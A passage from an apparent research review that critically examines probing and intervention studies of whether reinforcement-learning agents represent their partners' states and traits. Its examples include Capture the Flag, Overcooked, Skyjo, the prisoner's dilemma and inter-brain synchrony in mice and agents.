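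One unit was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding a flag. After 45,000 games, this information was spread over many units, but by about 200,000 games a single unit encoded it. To find such units, the researchers looked for the one unit and threshold that best predicted the answer to a yes-or-no question about the game. They counted the unit as distinctly selective if this rule was right more than 97% of the time.

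That figure is plain accuracy, so if a teammate held a flag only 2% of the time, a unit that never became active would score 98%. The balanced probes avoid this problem, so they are better evidence than the single units.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) later wrote in *Capture the Flag*, an account for general readers, that the agents "effectively develop an intuition" for the game. The probes support a narrower conclusion, that the agents' hidden states contain information about the flags, the bases and the other players that a linear probe can extract.

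### Passing states and lasting traits

Whether a teammate is holding a flag can change within seconds, whereas a trait such as cooperativeness or skill stays with a player from game to game. A network only has to register the current situation, or retain information about a recent event, to encode who holds a flag. Encoding a trait also requires it to combine evidence from different moments and separate the player's own tendencies from the circumstances.

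Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built this distinction into a network that predicts the behaviour of other agents. Its character net summarises what an agent did in past episodes, and its mental state net summarises what the agent has done so far in the current one. A third part combines the two summaries to predict what the agent will do next.

Their simplest experiment shows what estimating a trait involves. Each observed agent moves at random on a grid, choosing among five actions with probabilities that never change. These probabilities are the agent's trait. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew them from a distribution with a setting α, where a low value produces agents that nearly always repeat one action and a high value produces more varied ones. For an ideal observer who has seen an agent take an action once, the chance that it takes the same action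 next is

(α + 1) / (5α + 1).

With α = 0.01 this is about 96%, and with α = 3 it is 25%, only slightly more than the 20% the observer assumed beforehand. The trained network came close to these ideal predictions, so it had learned both to estimate an individual's trait and to judge how much a single action reveals about it. But it was trained to predict other agents' behaviour, and the policies in the two probing studies were not, so this result does not show that they would form similar estimates.

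The Capture the Flag probes tested for temporary states of the game, at most 20 frames (about 1.3 seconds) into the past or future, rather than for what kind of player the teammate was. The researchers also calculated an Elo rating, a standard measure of skill, for every agent in the population. They could therefore have run the same agent with teammates of very different ratings and used a probe to predict the teammate's rating from the agent's hidden state.

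An agent's final landmark in the navigation task falls between a momentary choice and a lasting trait. Another agent may head for the same landmark throughout an episode, but after shuffling it chooses again when a new layout appears. The lasting trait in that study was the preference for a particular landmark, such as agent 3's for landmark 3. Matiisen and colleagues reasonably treated this preference as a nuisance, because it made their probes' scores meaningless. To study it as a trait, they would have needed to train each agent with many partners whose favourites differed, so that the agent had to work out each partner's favourite from its behaviour.

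The same distinction applies to cooperativeness: a probe for the trait should still recognise a usually cooperative player who has just defected.

### Decodable information and its use

Defining knowledge as decodability makes it easy to measure, but an agent can meet this definition without using the information. It would count as knowing where its teammate is even if every outgoing connection from the unit that encodes the position had a weight of zero.

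*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) trained simulated humanoids to play football in teams of two. It used Jaderberg and colleagues' definition of knowledge, but also fitted each probe to the raw observations from five consecutive steps for comparison. Whether the teammate was the player closest to the ball was easier to decode from the network's hidden state than from these observations, which suggests that the network had done some useful computing. But the raw observations were better for decoding whether the teammate had fallen over, so probing the hidden state alone might have led the researchers to credit the network with knowledge that was clearer in its input.

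The football researchers also measured how much the other players affected an agent's behaviour by moving one object to a random place on the pitch and calculating how much the agent's action probabilities changed. After about five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times as much effect as moving the teammate, and 700 times as much as moving an opponent. By the end of training, the ball had less than five times the effect of the teammate and about ten times the effect of an opponent. The policy had therefore become much more sensitive to where other players were. This is evidence that it used their positions, but it does not show which of the decodable features, if any, affected its actions.

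In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) also compared probes on a network's input with probes on its internal layers. The network belonged to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Many human chess concepts were easier to decode from the internal layers than from the input. The researchers state that their method can measure only correlation, not whether a concept causes the program's moves.

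Bush and colleagues' work on Sokoban provides the kind of evidence that the two 2018 studies lacked, though in a single-player game. When they used trained probes to steer the agent's own route, they succeeded 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for randomly initialised probes. When they steered the routes of boxes, they succeeded 56% to 81% of the time with trained probes and 4% to 32% with random ones.

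A small follow-up experiment, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, tried to extend this approach to another agent's goal. Two agents had to reach separate goals through three corridors, and they lost reward if they collided. Each agent was told its own goal but not its partner's. The researcher used probes to predict the partner's corridor and evaluated them by F1 score. Guessing would score about one third here, and a perfect probe would score 1. The probes scored 0.344 at the start and 0.903 by the fifth step.

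This design has an advantage over the navigation task, which had no probe on the raw observation for comparison. In that task, goals were assigned privately, so an agent could not guess its partner's goal from the starting layout, and the probe began at chance. By the fifth step, however, the partner may already have been in or near its corridor, so the rise to 0.903 could reflect little more than the partner's current position.

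The intervention added the probe's direction to the agent's hidden state. This slightly changed the agent's immediate action probabilities, but not its behaviour over the rest of the episode. The effect was larger than that of a random direction for only one of the three corridors, where it was 1.35 times as large. The researcher suspects that the policy uses information about the partner's goal from directions other than the one the probe found. Emneby and colleagues' results suggest that a failed intervention of this kind is weak evidence that the policy does not use the goal.

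The two agents also shared one network, which the researcher describes as a serious confound. Each agent therefore trained only with a partner that behaved exactly as it would have with the same goal. A test with a differently trained partner would show whether the agent can recognise the goals of others. Sharing weights cannot by itself reveal a partner's private goal, and the chance-level score at the start suggests that the goal had not leaked.

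Interventions are also harder to evaluate in games with several agents. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a changed action alters the history on which later decisions depend, so measuring only the next action may miss the larger effect. In the navigation task, researchers would need to alter an agent's hidden layer so that the probe decodes a different destination for one partner, then let the rest of the episode play out. If the agent uses that information, it should end up more often at the landmark that the partner now appears to be leaving free.

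## Partners' abilities in a cooking game, and when such encodings arise

Unlike the two early studies, Mon-Williams and colleagues probed for a lasting trait of another agent, in a cooking game where partners differ in how fast they work at each of two tasks. After training only on reward, a network contained decodable information about those speeds. A similar network contained less of this information when the agent could not choose its partner's task. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that reward alone can produce partner modelling, but only where modelling the partner helps the agent earn more reward. The agents' behaviour supports this conclusion better than the probe results do.

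### A kitchen with fast and slow partners

In Overcooked-AI, two agents share a small kitchen and earn a joint reward for every soup they deliver. Mon-Williams and colleagues split the work into preparing ingredients (task 1) and serving soup (task 2). The learning agent can do either task, and at any step it can use an extra action to set which task its partner works on.

All the partners run the same two pretrained networks, one for each task. They differ only in their cooldowns, the number of steps they wait between actions. Each partner has a separate cooldown for each task, and this pair of cooldowns is the hidden trait. Both are drawn independently, from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 in training and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 in testing. The learning agent's cooldown is always 2.

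An example with made-up numbers shows why the trait matters. Suppose a soup takes ten moves to prepare and ten to serve. The agent moves every third step. Its partner moves every second step when preparing but only every ninth step when serving. If the partner prepares and the agent serves, the two jobs take 20 and 30 steps, so the pair can finish a soup every 30 steps. If they swap, serving takes 90 steps, so they can finish a soup only every 90 steps. If the partner were instead fast at serving and slow at preparing, it would be better for the partner to serve and the agent to prepare.

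The learning agent's network is recurrent, with a hidden state of 128 numbers. It trained for 15 million steps. For the first 5 million, it also earned small rewards for filling the pot and starting to cook. Mon-Williams and colleagues compared it with three other agents:

| Agent | Memory | Partners in training | Sets the partner's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | Many | Yes |
| Memoryless | No | Many | Yes |
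| Single-partner | Yes | One | Yes |
| Without influence | Yes | Many | No |

Across five kitchens, the full agent delivered more soups than the memoryless and single-partner agents, and its partners spent more of their time on the task they were faster at. Cooldowns 2 and 3 appear in both the training and test sets, so four of the 25 possible test pairs could have come up in training. The other 21 are new, so memorising partners is unlikely to explain the full agent's lead.

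### What the probes found

Mon-Williams and colleagues then paired the three recurrent agents with 46 partners, from 20 random starting states in each kitchen. They fitted linear probes to predict the partner's speed at one task from the agent's hidden states, averaged from the start of the episode up to step t. They used separate probes for the two tasks and for different values of t, and gave partial credit for predictions that were close.

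At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than the baseline. They improved over the episode for all three agents. They did best on the full agent, less well on the single-partner agent and worst on the agent without influence.

The single-partner agent did not need to distinguish partners during training, because it only ever met one. Its hidden states still contained decodable information about the speeds of new partners. Some of the partner information in the full agent may therefore also have arisen for reasons unrelated to any need for it.

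The baseline was a probe trained on random vectors with the true labels, so it could learn only which speeds were most common. Beating it shows that the speeds can be decoded from the network, but not whether the network computed them or they were already present in its observations. A probe on the raw observations or on an untrained copy of the network would have been a better baseline.

Averaging the hidden states is also a problem because it can accumulate evidence that no single hidden state contains. Suppose one unit is active only when an onion has just gone into the pot, which happens on 5% of steps with a fast partner and 1.7% with a slow one. A probe given the unit's activity at a single step could tell the two partners apart only about 52% of the time. Given the average over 400 steps, it would be right about 97% of the time, even if the network had no memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues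 did not probe the memoryless agent, which would have shown how much averaging alone contributes. They could have tested the recurrent agents' memory by probing the hidden state at step t by itself, and made the input baseline fair by averaging the raw observations over the same steps.

They also split the data by random seed, so every partner appeared in both the training and the held-out set. With only 46 partners, the probe could have memorised them individually. This is less damaging here than in most designs, because the partners differ only in their speeds, so a probe that recognises a partner must be using some effect of those speeds. But the score doesn't show that the network represents speed on a scale, or represents the two speeds separately. Holding out whole pairs of speeds would test this. For example, the probe could be trained on some partners with cooldown 3 at task 1 and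 others with cooldown 8 at task 2, then tested on a partner with both.

Finally, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained each agent five times per kitchen and kept the run with the highest reward. If encoding the partner's speed raises reward, this selection favours runs in which the agent learned to encode it. The results show that such an encoding can arise, but not how often it does.

### The agent's own assignments

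A more serious objection is that the agent may store its own decisions. An agent that assigns tasks well will usually send a partner who is fast with ingredients to prepare ingredients, so a probe could predict the partner's speeds from a record of past assignments. Actions that reveal a trait are a general problem for probing, but here they also affect the main comparison, because the agent without influence has no assignments to store. We would expect its probe scores to be lower, as they are, if the probes were mostly detecting stored assignments.

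To assign tasks well, the agent has to respond to the partner's speed, but it doesn't have to estimate it. For example, the agent could leave the partner on its current task while work is progressing and change the task when work stalls. This rule requires remembering only the current task and the time since anything last happened. Partners would still spend most of their time on the task they were faster at, so a probe on the averaged hidden states would still predict their speeds.

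A different simple rule would reverse the correlation that Mon-Williams and colleagues found. If the agent changed the partner's task after each finished job, partners would spend most of their time on the task they were slower at, because it takes them longer. The time shares would indicate their speeds just as well.

### A change of partner halfway through

In another experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced the partner in the middle of an episode without resetting the agent's memory. They trained a separate agent for this, changing its partner in half of the training episodes at a random moment between 30% and 70% of the way through. In the tests, after 300 of 600 steps, they replaced a partner who was fast at task 1 and slow at task 2 with one who had the opposite strengths.

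In all three kitchens tested, the rate of soup delivery fell after the change and then rose again. The agent assigned its partner mostly to task 1 before the change and mostly to task 2 afterwards. The researchers also mapped the hidden states in two dimensions using UMAP, which places similar states close together. After the change, the average hidden states moved to the region occupied by episodes in which the partner had been fast at task 2 throughout.

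This answers part of the objection about stored assignments. An agent that chose an assignment from the layout or the starting positions and then kept to it would not have reversed it. The agent can't have relied only on a record of its past assignments either, because that record favoured the old assignment. Some information about the new partner's work must have influenced its decisions, which is the study's best evidence that the agent uses information about its partner.

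The experiment included no probes, so the objections about the missing input baseline, the averaging, the split by seed and the choice of the best run still apply. Speeds and assignments reversed together, so the UMAP result cannot distinguish between them. The rule that changes tasks when work stalls would also recover from a change of partner, even though it doesn't estimate speeds.

A researcher could distinguish this rule from a real estimate by overriding the agent. After the agent has worked with a partner for a while, the researcher would force the partner onto its slower task for a few steps and then return control to the agent. An agent with an estimate of both speeds should switch the partner back at once, while one following the rule would wait until work stalled.

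Changing the memory directly would be a stronger test. As future work, Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest starting an episode with the final hidden state from an earlier episode with the same partner, to see whether the agent adapts faster than it does with an empty memory. Mismatching the memory and the partner would be more revealing. An agent given the memory from an episode with a partner who is fast with ingredients should assign tasks badly at first when paired with one who is fast at serving. The memory should come from episodes with randomly assigned tasks, since otherwise the agent might only be continuing its old assignments.

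A small intervention test in the same game shows that a change in behaviour is not enough by itself to explain what an intervention did. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* added a probe's direction for dishes to a pretrained agent's activations. The team's score fell by 20 points, but it was unclear how the agent's behaviour had changed.

### Agents that cannot see their partners

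Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained "blind" agents, which received only their own position, the direction they faced and the object they were holding. Their partners prepared ingredients and differed in how often they acted at random. The six test partners did so 0%, 5%, 10%, 90%, 95% or 100% of the time.

The blind agent trained with many partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a blind agent trained with a single partner and 1.08 for a memoryless one. The researchers interpret this as evidence that partner modelling emerges even when the agent cannot see its partner.

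Both gaps have other possible explanations. A blind agent cannot see the pot, so without memory it cannot track whether it has already filled the pot. The memoryless agent could therefore fail even if all partners were identical. The single-partner agent had no practice with a range of partners, so it might also lose to a policy that does most of the cooking itself, whoever the partner is. An average over all six partners cannot show whether the better agent treated reliable and erratic partners differently.

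Mon-Williams and colleagues report no probes for these agents, although probing would have been most informative here. The current input contains almost nothing about the partner, so a probe that predicted the partner's reliability from a single hidden state would be clear evidence of memory.

### Does the encoding arise only when it matters?

The claim that modelling emerges "only when it matters" rests mainly on the agent without influence, but removing that agent's control also changed the evidence it received. Mon-Williams and colleagues switched its partner's task for it, apparently halfway through each episode, so that the agent would see both tasks. Before the switch, the partner had worked at only one task, and its speed at the other was independent of anything the agent had observed, so no network could have encoded it. The full agent could try its partner at both tasks whenever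 it chose.

Control therefore gave the agent an incentive to track speeds, a way to discover them, and assignments that reveal them. To isolate the effect of the incentive, researchers could feed both trained networks the same recordings of episodes in which tasks change at random. If the probes still did better on the agent trained with control, the difference would have to come from training.

The way Mon-Williams and colleagues chose the learning agent's speed gives the claim some further support. They found that when the agent was faster, training settled on a policy that did not depend on the partner. In the earlier example, an agent that moved at every step could do all twenty moves for a soup alone in 20 steps, so its partner's speeds would hardly matter. When the agent was slower, training struggled to find an effective policy at all. The researchers therefore chose a cooldown of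 2, which means they tuned the game to favour partner modelling. They report no probe scores for the other speeds. Plotting probe accuracy against the agent's own speed would test their claim more directly than the comparison they made.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, ran a cleaner version of this test, although without other agents. In one task, the agent learns at the start which way a treasure lies, then walks down a corridor and has to turn toward it at the end. They added randomly drifting quantities that the agent could observe but that had no effect on its reward. They then estimated how much information the hidden state held about each part of the situation, compared with what an ideal observer would infer.

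During training, the hidden state came to hold more information about the position and the treasure, and less about the irrelevant quantities. Both trends continued long after the agent had reached the best possible policy. But with four irrelevant quantities, the hidden state still held more information about them than about the relevant facts, because there was more to know about them. Training on reward therefore reduces the irrelevant information in memory without removing all of it. This fits the cooking game, where speeds were harder to decode for the agent without influence, but could still be decoded.

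Lambrechts and colleagues also repeated their measurements on episodes in which some or all of the actions were random. The information about what an ideal observer would infer was lower when more actions were random, but it still grew with training, so the agent's own choices could not explain the growth. The cooking study did not include such a check.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that a goal-directed agent whose behaviour is flexible enough must have learned a model that predicts its environment. A partner is part of the environment, so this result could in principle extend to partners. But the cooking agent pursues only one goal, and an agent can do well at one goal while knowing very little about its partner, as the rule that changes tasks when work stalls shows.

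### Hidden cards and extra prediction targets

In *SkyNet*, by contrast, the agent trained without extra targets seemed to encode nothing about the opponent's hidden cards. It played Skyjo, a game in which each player has twelve cards, most of them face down at first, and the lowest total wins. This baseline agent used MuZero, a method that learns a model of the game and plans by searching through it. Even without the extra targets, it was trained to predict future rewards and the moves its search favored.

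The extended agent had two further outputs, which predict who will win and how the players will rank. Before making any prediction, it also adds vectors to its internal state that identify the player it is evaluating, the player whose turn it is and the number of players. The researcher fitted linear probes to the internal states from 44,179 decisions in 150 games:

| Internal state | Opponent's face-down total | Own face-down total |
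|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | Not positive | Not positive |
| Extended agent, before adding player vectors | Not positive | Not positive |
| Extended agent, after adding player vectors | 0.168 | 0.076 |

The scores are R-squared values.

The extended agent also eventually played better than the baseline, winning 36.0% of games against it after 125 rounds of training and 75.3% after 1,000. When the researcher switched off the player vectors in the finished agent, the intact version beat the altered one in 81.1% of games. The agent therefore relies on those vectors, but this doesn't show that it relies on information about hidden cards.

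*SkyNet* attributes the positive scores to the extra prediction targets. The table gives little support for this, because the probes failed on the internal state before the player vectors were added, even though the targets had shaped that state too. Adding the vectors cannot supply any information about the cards beyond what the players' identities and the turn reveal, but it may have made existing information easier for a linear probe to extract. The researcher did not train one agent with only the extra targets and another with only the vectors, so their effects cannot be separated.

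There is a deeper problem with the target itself. In Skyjo, players do not look at their own face-down cards, so the opponent's behaviour cannot reveal what they are. The best available guess is roughly the number of face-down cards, which is visible, times the average value of a card. The average card in the deck is worth about 5.1, with a variance of about 17.9. If the number of face-down cards were spread evenly from 0 to 10, this guess would have an R-squared of about

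(5.1² × 10) / (5.1² × 10 + 5 × 17.9) ≈ 0.74,

where 10 is the variance of the number of cards and 5 is its average. Simple counting could therefore do much better than 0.168.

The negative scores are also suspicious, because the probes may have missed information that was there. For the true difference between the players' scores, the probe on the baseline agent had an R-squared of −1.062, far worse than predicting the average every time. A probe usually does this badly when it has fitted noise in its training data. This one had 512 activations to work with but only 150 games, and a player's face-down cards change little from one decision to the next, so decisions from the same game add little new data. The same activations gave an R-squared of about 0.75 for the number of face-down cards, which should have helped the probe predict their total.

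Reward alone may be enough for an agent to encode a hidden property when that property changes the best action and the agent can learn about it by acting. Extra training targets may help when the evidence is weak. The cooking game and Skyjo results suggest this, and it is plausible, but the two studies cannot establish it. They differ in their games, learning methods and probes, and an agent could not infer the face-down total in Skyjo by watching its opponent.

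*IRumAI* offers a better comparison among card games because a rummy player knows its own hand and reveals some of it through its choices. The policy had no memory and was not trained to predict the opponent's cards. The 13 cards that a probe on its activations ranked as most likely to be in the opponent's hand included 47.2% of that hand, compared with 37.3% for card counting.

But the policy's input lists every card that the opponent has openly picked up or discarded. A card that the opponent picked up and has not discarded must be in its hand, yet the card-counting baseline treats it like any other unseen card. On average, card counting had about 35 candidates for the opponent's 13 cards. If three of those cards were known for certain, guessing the other ten at random would get about 10 × 10/32 ≈ 3.1 right, for a total of 47% of the hand. The probe's whole advantage could therefore come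 from a few cards copied from the input. No probe was run on the raw input to rule this out.

This policy began by imitating a program that tracks the opponent's draws and discards, so it may have acquired the information then rather than from reward. A version trained without imitation eventually played about as well. Probing that version would show whether reward alone is enough for a policy to learn this information.

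### When reward carries the information

Extra training targets can concern only the agent itself. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent encoder to predict only the agent's own future reward. In each training step, the encoder had to pick out the reward that followed a given moment in an episode from the rewards that followed many other moments. The researchers then froze the encoder and fitted a linear classifier to identify which opponent the agent was facing.

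The classifier identified the opponent well above chance on held-out episodes in simplified poker, a predator-prey chase, and a food-collecting game. It also consistently outperformed the same classifier on an untrained encoder, a control missing from the cooking study. In poker, the classifier stayed near chance on the untrained encoder, so nearly all the information about the opponent came from training. Different opponents evidently lead to different rewards, and this was enough to make the encoder distinguish them.

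The policy's own training signal did not reach this encoder, so the result does not show that a policy trained on reward would do the same. The difference may be small, though, because many reinforcement learning methods, including the one used for the cooking agent, also train an estimate of future reward. If that estimate shares a memory with the policy, training already pushes that memory in a similar way to distinguish partners who lead to different rewards. Whether it does so may depend on the strength of the learning signal, as in Allchin's experiments, where a stronger learning algorithm produced a decodable state and a weaker one did not.

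A useful estimate may have no effect if it becomes accurate too late in training. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) trained an agent to collect food in fog, with a separate module to predict where its opponent was heading. When they trained both from scratch, the module's early predictions were little better than noise. The agent learned to ignore them and rarely recovered, so the researchers had to train the module first. Even then, the module gave no benefit against an opponent that simply followed the agent, or on a map with so much food that agents did well without it.

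The most relevant new evidence on cooperation itself comes from Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained agents with memory to play a prisoner's dilemma over 100 rounds. Half the games were against another learning agent and half were against a fixed opponent defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. These probabilities describe how cooperative an opponent is and how it responds to being exploited. The agents never received the probabilities or a label for the kind of opponent.

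The agents learned to cooperate with each other, but they ended up defecting when the researchers removed the fixed opponents or told the agents whom they were facing. In a separate test, an agent trained only against fixed opponents moved towards the best reply to each one within a single game. Weis and colleagues argue that this adaptability leads to cooperation. An agent that adapts can be pushed into cooperating on unfavourable terms, and when two such agents try to push each other in this way, both become more cooperative.

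Both training methods produced cooperation, although one used reward alone and the other also taught the agent to predict the course of the game. This suggests that reward can be enough for an agent to learn about its opponent's behaviour when opponents vary and nothing in the input identifies them. However, the evidence is behavioural, and the researchers do not report probes for the five probabilities.

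Such probes would have to account for the agent's own moves. For example, an opponent that always cooperates and one that copies the agent's last move behave identically as long as the agent cooperates. The agent does best to defect against the first, but usually does better by cooperating with the second. It can't tell them apart until it defects, however much it remembers, so researchers should score probes separately on games where the agent has defected and games where it has not.

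## Disrupting the activity that two interacting agents share

A probe needs a label, such as a partner's speed or destination, so researchers can find only the properties they thought to look for. In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) searched without labels for activity that rises and falls together in both members of an interacting pair, first in the brains of mice and then in the networks of agents trained by reinforcement learning. When they removed this activity from one agent of each pair, that agent got worse at chasing the other.

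### How to find shared activity

The method is called partial least squares correlation. It starts with recordings of both networks at the same T moments, arranged as two tables, X and Y, with a row for each unit and a column for each moment. Zhang and colleagues scaled each unit's activity to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then took four steps:

1. For every pair of units, one from each network, they computed how strongly the two vary together. The results form the cross-covariance matrix, C = XYᵀ/T.
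2. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into C = W₁ΔW₂ᵀ. Each column of W₁ is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the first network's units, and the same column of W₂ is the matching direction in the second network. The diagonal of Δ gives the covariance along each matched pair, largest first.
3. They shifted one recording in time relative to the other by a random amount, 10,000 times. A pair of directions counts as shared if its covariance and its correlation both exceed 97.5% of the values from shifted data. Counting stops at the first pair that fails.
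4. Whatever activity remains at right angles to the shared directions forms the unique subspace.

Suppose network A has two units, network B has two units, and the recording lasts four steps:

| Step | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Each unit in A has a correlation of only 0.5 with each unit in B, and all four entries of C are 1. Scaling the units would halve these entries without changing the directions. The decomposition gives one pair of directions with equal weights on both units, and a second pair with a covariance of 0. In the first pair, A1 + A2 and B1 + B2 match perfectly, since both are 2, 2, −2, −2 over the four steps. In the second, A1 − A2 is 2, −2, 2, −2 and B1 − B2 is 2, −2, −2, 2, which are uncorrelated. Half of each network's variance is therefore shared and half is unique.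 However, four steps would be far too few to pass the test with shifted data.

In effect, the other network's activity takes the place of a probe's label. The method can therefore find something that no one thought to look for, but researchers then have to work out what it is by comparing the shared activity with what the two agents were doing.

### Shared activity in mice

Zhang and colleagues recorded from the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps regulate social behaviour. Pairs of mice spent 10 minutes on either side of a solid divider and then 20 minutes together. While they were together, about 30% of the variance in the activity of inhibitory neurons was shared, compared with about 5% for excitatory neurons. With the divider in place, neither type had significant shared directions. The mice were still in the same cage under the same light, so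 common surroundings alone cannot explain the shared activity.

Common movement might explain the shared activity. A social media post, *subtooting prestige neuroscience*, objects that the study shows only that simultaneous movements accompany simultaneous, brain-wide changes in activity. Zhang and colleagues had tested a version of this explanation by tracking 75 features of the mice's posture and movement. Coordinated behaviour made up only 9% of the variation in these features. All the tracked behaviour of both mice explained about 28% of the variance in the inhibitory neurons' shared activity, and about a fifth of that 28% came specifically from the partner's independent behaviour.

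This only partly answers the objection. A fifth of 28% is about 6% of the shared activity, which is a minimum because the calculation leaves out anything that either mouse's behaviour could explain. But nearly three quarters of the shared activity matched none of the tracked behaviour, and some of it could reflect a general state, such as arousal, that rises in both mice during a fight.

### A chaser and an explorer

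Zhang and colleagues then trained two agents, a chaser and an explorer, on a 10-by-10 grid. Both earn rewards for visiting new tiles. When they collide, the chaser gains reward and the explorer loses reward.

Each agent receives 200 numbers per step. The first 100 mark its own tile. The other 100 mark its partner's tile if the partner is within a 7 by 7 field of view, and are all zero otherwise. A simple recurrent network of 256 units takes these numbers and produces a score for each of four moves and an estimate of future reward. The two agents share no weights. Ten pairs trained for 80 million steps each.

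For comparison, ten "non-social" pairs trained without rewards for collisions and without seeing each other. They learned to visit new tiles but collided no more than untrained agents. The social chasers learned to follow the explorer, keep it in view and collide with it.

The trained social agents had significantly more shared directions than the non-social ones, and a stronger correlation along the top direction. A classifier could also detect collisions, and whether the partner was approaching or escaping, from a social agent's hidden state but not from a non-social agent's. The classifier result is weak evidence that the social agents computed this information, because only they received their partner's location as input.

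The study's abstract states that shared activity emerged as social interaction did. The evidence for this is mainly a comparison of social and non-social agents after training. For changes during training, Zhang and colleagues report a different measure, the partner representation. This is the share of variance in the activity behind the four action scores that the partner's behaviour explains, after accounting for the agent's own behaviour. It rose in social chasers and fell in non-social ones. Chasers with a stronger partner representation also collided more often.

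The correlation with collisions could reflect causation in either direction. A chaser receives the explorer's location only while the explorer is in view, so a chaser that follows well gets more input about its partner, and that alone could raise the share of activity that the partner explains. The chaser also had a stronger partner representation than the explorer, even when Zhang and colleagues changed the sizes of the rewards. This finding fits better with the idea that agents learn what they need.

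### Removing the shared components

The network computes its action scores as Wh + b, where h is the hidden state. Zhang and colleagues found the chaser's top ten shared directions from recorded games, and collected them in a matrix P. In new games, they computed the scores from

(I − PPᵀ)h

instead of h, which deletes the activity along those ten directions and leaves the rest. In the small example, deleting A's shared direction turns its activity at both step 1 and step 3 into (1, −1). An action score that depended on the difference between those two steps could no longer distinguish them.

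Without the shared components, the chaser collided with the explorer significantly less often and kept it in view less of the time, and the average distance between them grew. Zhang and colleagues describe the reduction in social actions as substantial but show its size only in graphs.

As a control, they removed 25 other directions, all at right angles to the shared ones. They derived these directions from activity whose timing they had scrambled separately for each unit, and used 25 because that many carried about as much variance as the ten shared directions. Removing them caused no significant decline, so the effect of the main intervention did not come simply from deleting a large amount of activity.

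But two sets of directions with the same variance can differ greatly in how much they affect the agent's moves. The four action scores can depend on at most four directions out of 256 at any one step, so deleting activity changes the next move only to the extent that the activity overlaps with those four. The shared directions may overlap with them much more than the scrambled ones do, and removing the shared directions would then disrupt almost anything the chaser does. A stricter control would remove unique directions that change the action scores by the same amount as the shared ones do.

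The three measures also cannot distinguish a loss of social behaviour from a general loss of competence, because a chaser that wandered aimlessly would score badly on all of them. Zhang and colleagues could have counted how many new tiles the chaser still visited. If the chaser explored as well as before but no longer followed its partner, that would show the damage was specific to social behaviour.

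### Whether synchrony itself matters

UCLA's press release, *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, presents the experiment as direct evidence that synchronised patterns "causally drive social interactions", but the experiment does not support this. The chaser's network has no access to the explorer's hidden state, so a correlation between the two networks' activity cannot affect the chaser's moves. Only the chaser's own activity can affect them, whether or not it matches activity in another network.

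In another test, Zhang and colleagues paired their chasers with a partner that moved at random. Such a partner has no network for the chaser to synchronise with, yet social chasers still collided with it more often than non-social ones did. A chaser can therefore chase without shared activity, but it needs information about where to go, and the shared directions evidently contained some of that information.

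### Shared input and shared positions

Researchers who record several human brains at once have long debated what shared activity means. Varlet and Richardson (2026), in *An embedded and embodied neuroscience of interpersonal synchrony*, point out that activity in two brains can match because each brain responds separately to the same surroundings. Comparing real recordings with time-shifted ones does not rule this out, because shifting removes any common timing, whatever its source. In simulations reported in *Measuring information alignment in hyperscanning research with representational analyses*, scrambling what the brains were processing barely reduced their synchrony as long as the timing stayed the same.

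To test whether shared input explains the shared activity, Zhang and colleagues let non-social agents see their partner, either within the usual field of view or across the whole grid. These agents still had almost no shared directions, so receiving the same input is not enough to produce them. However, the agents gained nothing from knowing where their partner was, and the training penalised large weights, so their networks had probably learned to ignore that input. The researchers also report that the shared activity did not simply come from both agents making the same moves.

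A chaser and an explorer can also share a position. Suppose each network has a unit that encodes only how far east its own agent is. If the chaser follows one tile behind the explorer, the two units' activity will rise and fall together. The method would count these units as shared, although neither encodes anything about the other agent. Non-social agents wander independently, so their units would not match, however much of the grid they could see. Zhang and colleagues found this same pattern.

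Removing such a unit would also make the chaser worse at chasing. The chaser's input gives its own and the explorer's locations on the grid, not the direction to the explorer, so it has to combine both locations to know which way to go.

The shared activity cannot consist only of each agent's own position, because the explorer's behaviour explained some of the chaser's top shared direction even after the researchers accounted for the chaser's own position and moves. But the removal deleted information about the chaser and the explorer together, so it is unclear which loss made the chaser worse. Researchers could separate the two effects by deleting only the directions that predict the explorer's position when the chaser is on a given tile.

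### Why the method misses lasting traits

The method has a more basic limitation for a trait such as cooperativeness, because it finds activity that changes over time in both networks and a lasting trait does not change during a game. If a network held a constant estimate of 0.8 for its partner's cooperativeness, normalizing the activity to an average of 0 would remove that estimate before the analysis began. Combining many games between the same two agents would not help, since the partner stays the same. An estimate that was still changing as evidence came in would not be removed this way, but it would count as shared only if something in the partner's network changed at the same time.

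Zhang and colleagues also found shared activity in three other games, one of which, Coins, is a social dilemma. A red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid and collect red and blue coins. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. An agent's cooperativeness would be its tendency to leave the other's coins alone. Shared activity in this game does not show that either agent encodes how cooperative the other is. To test for that, researchers would need to pair one trained agent with many partners that differ in how often they take its coins, then compare the agent's hidden states across partners.

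### Removing units with known roles

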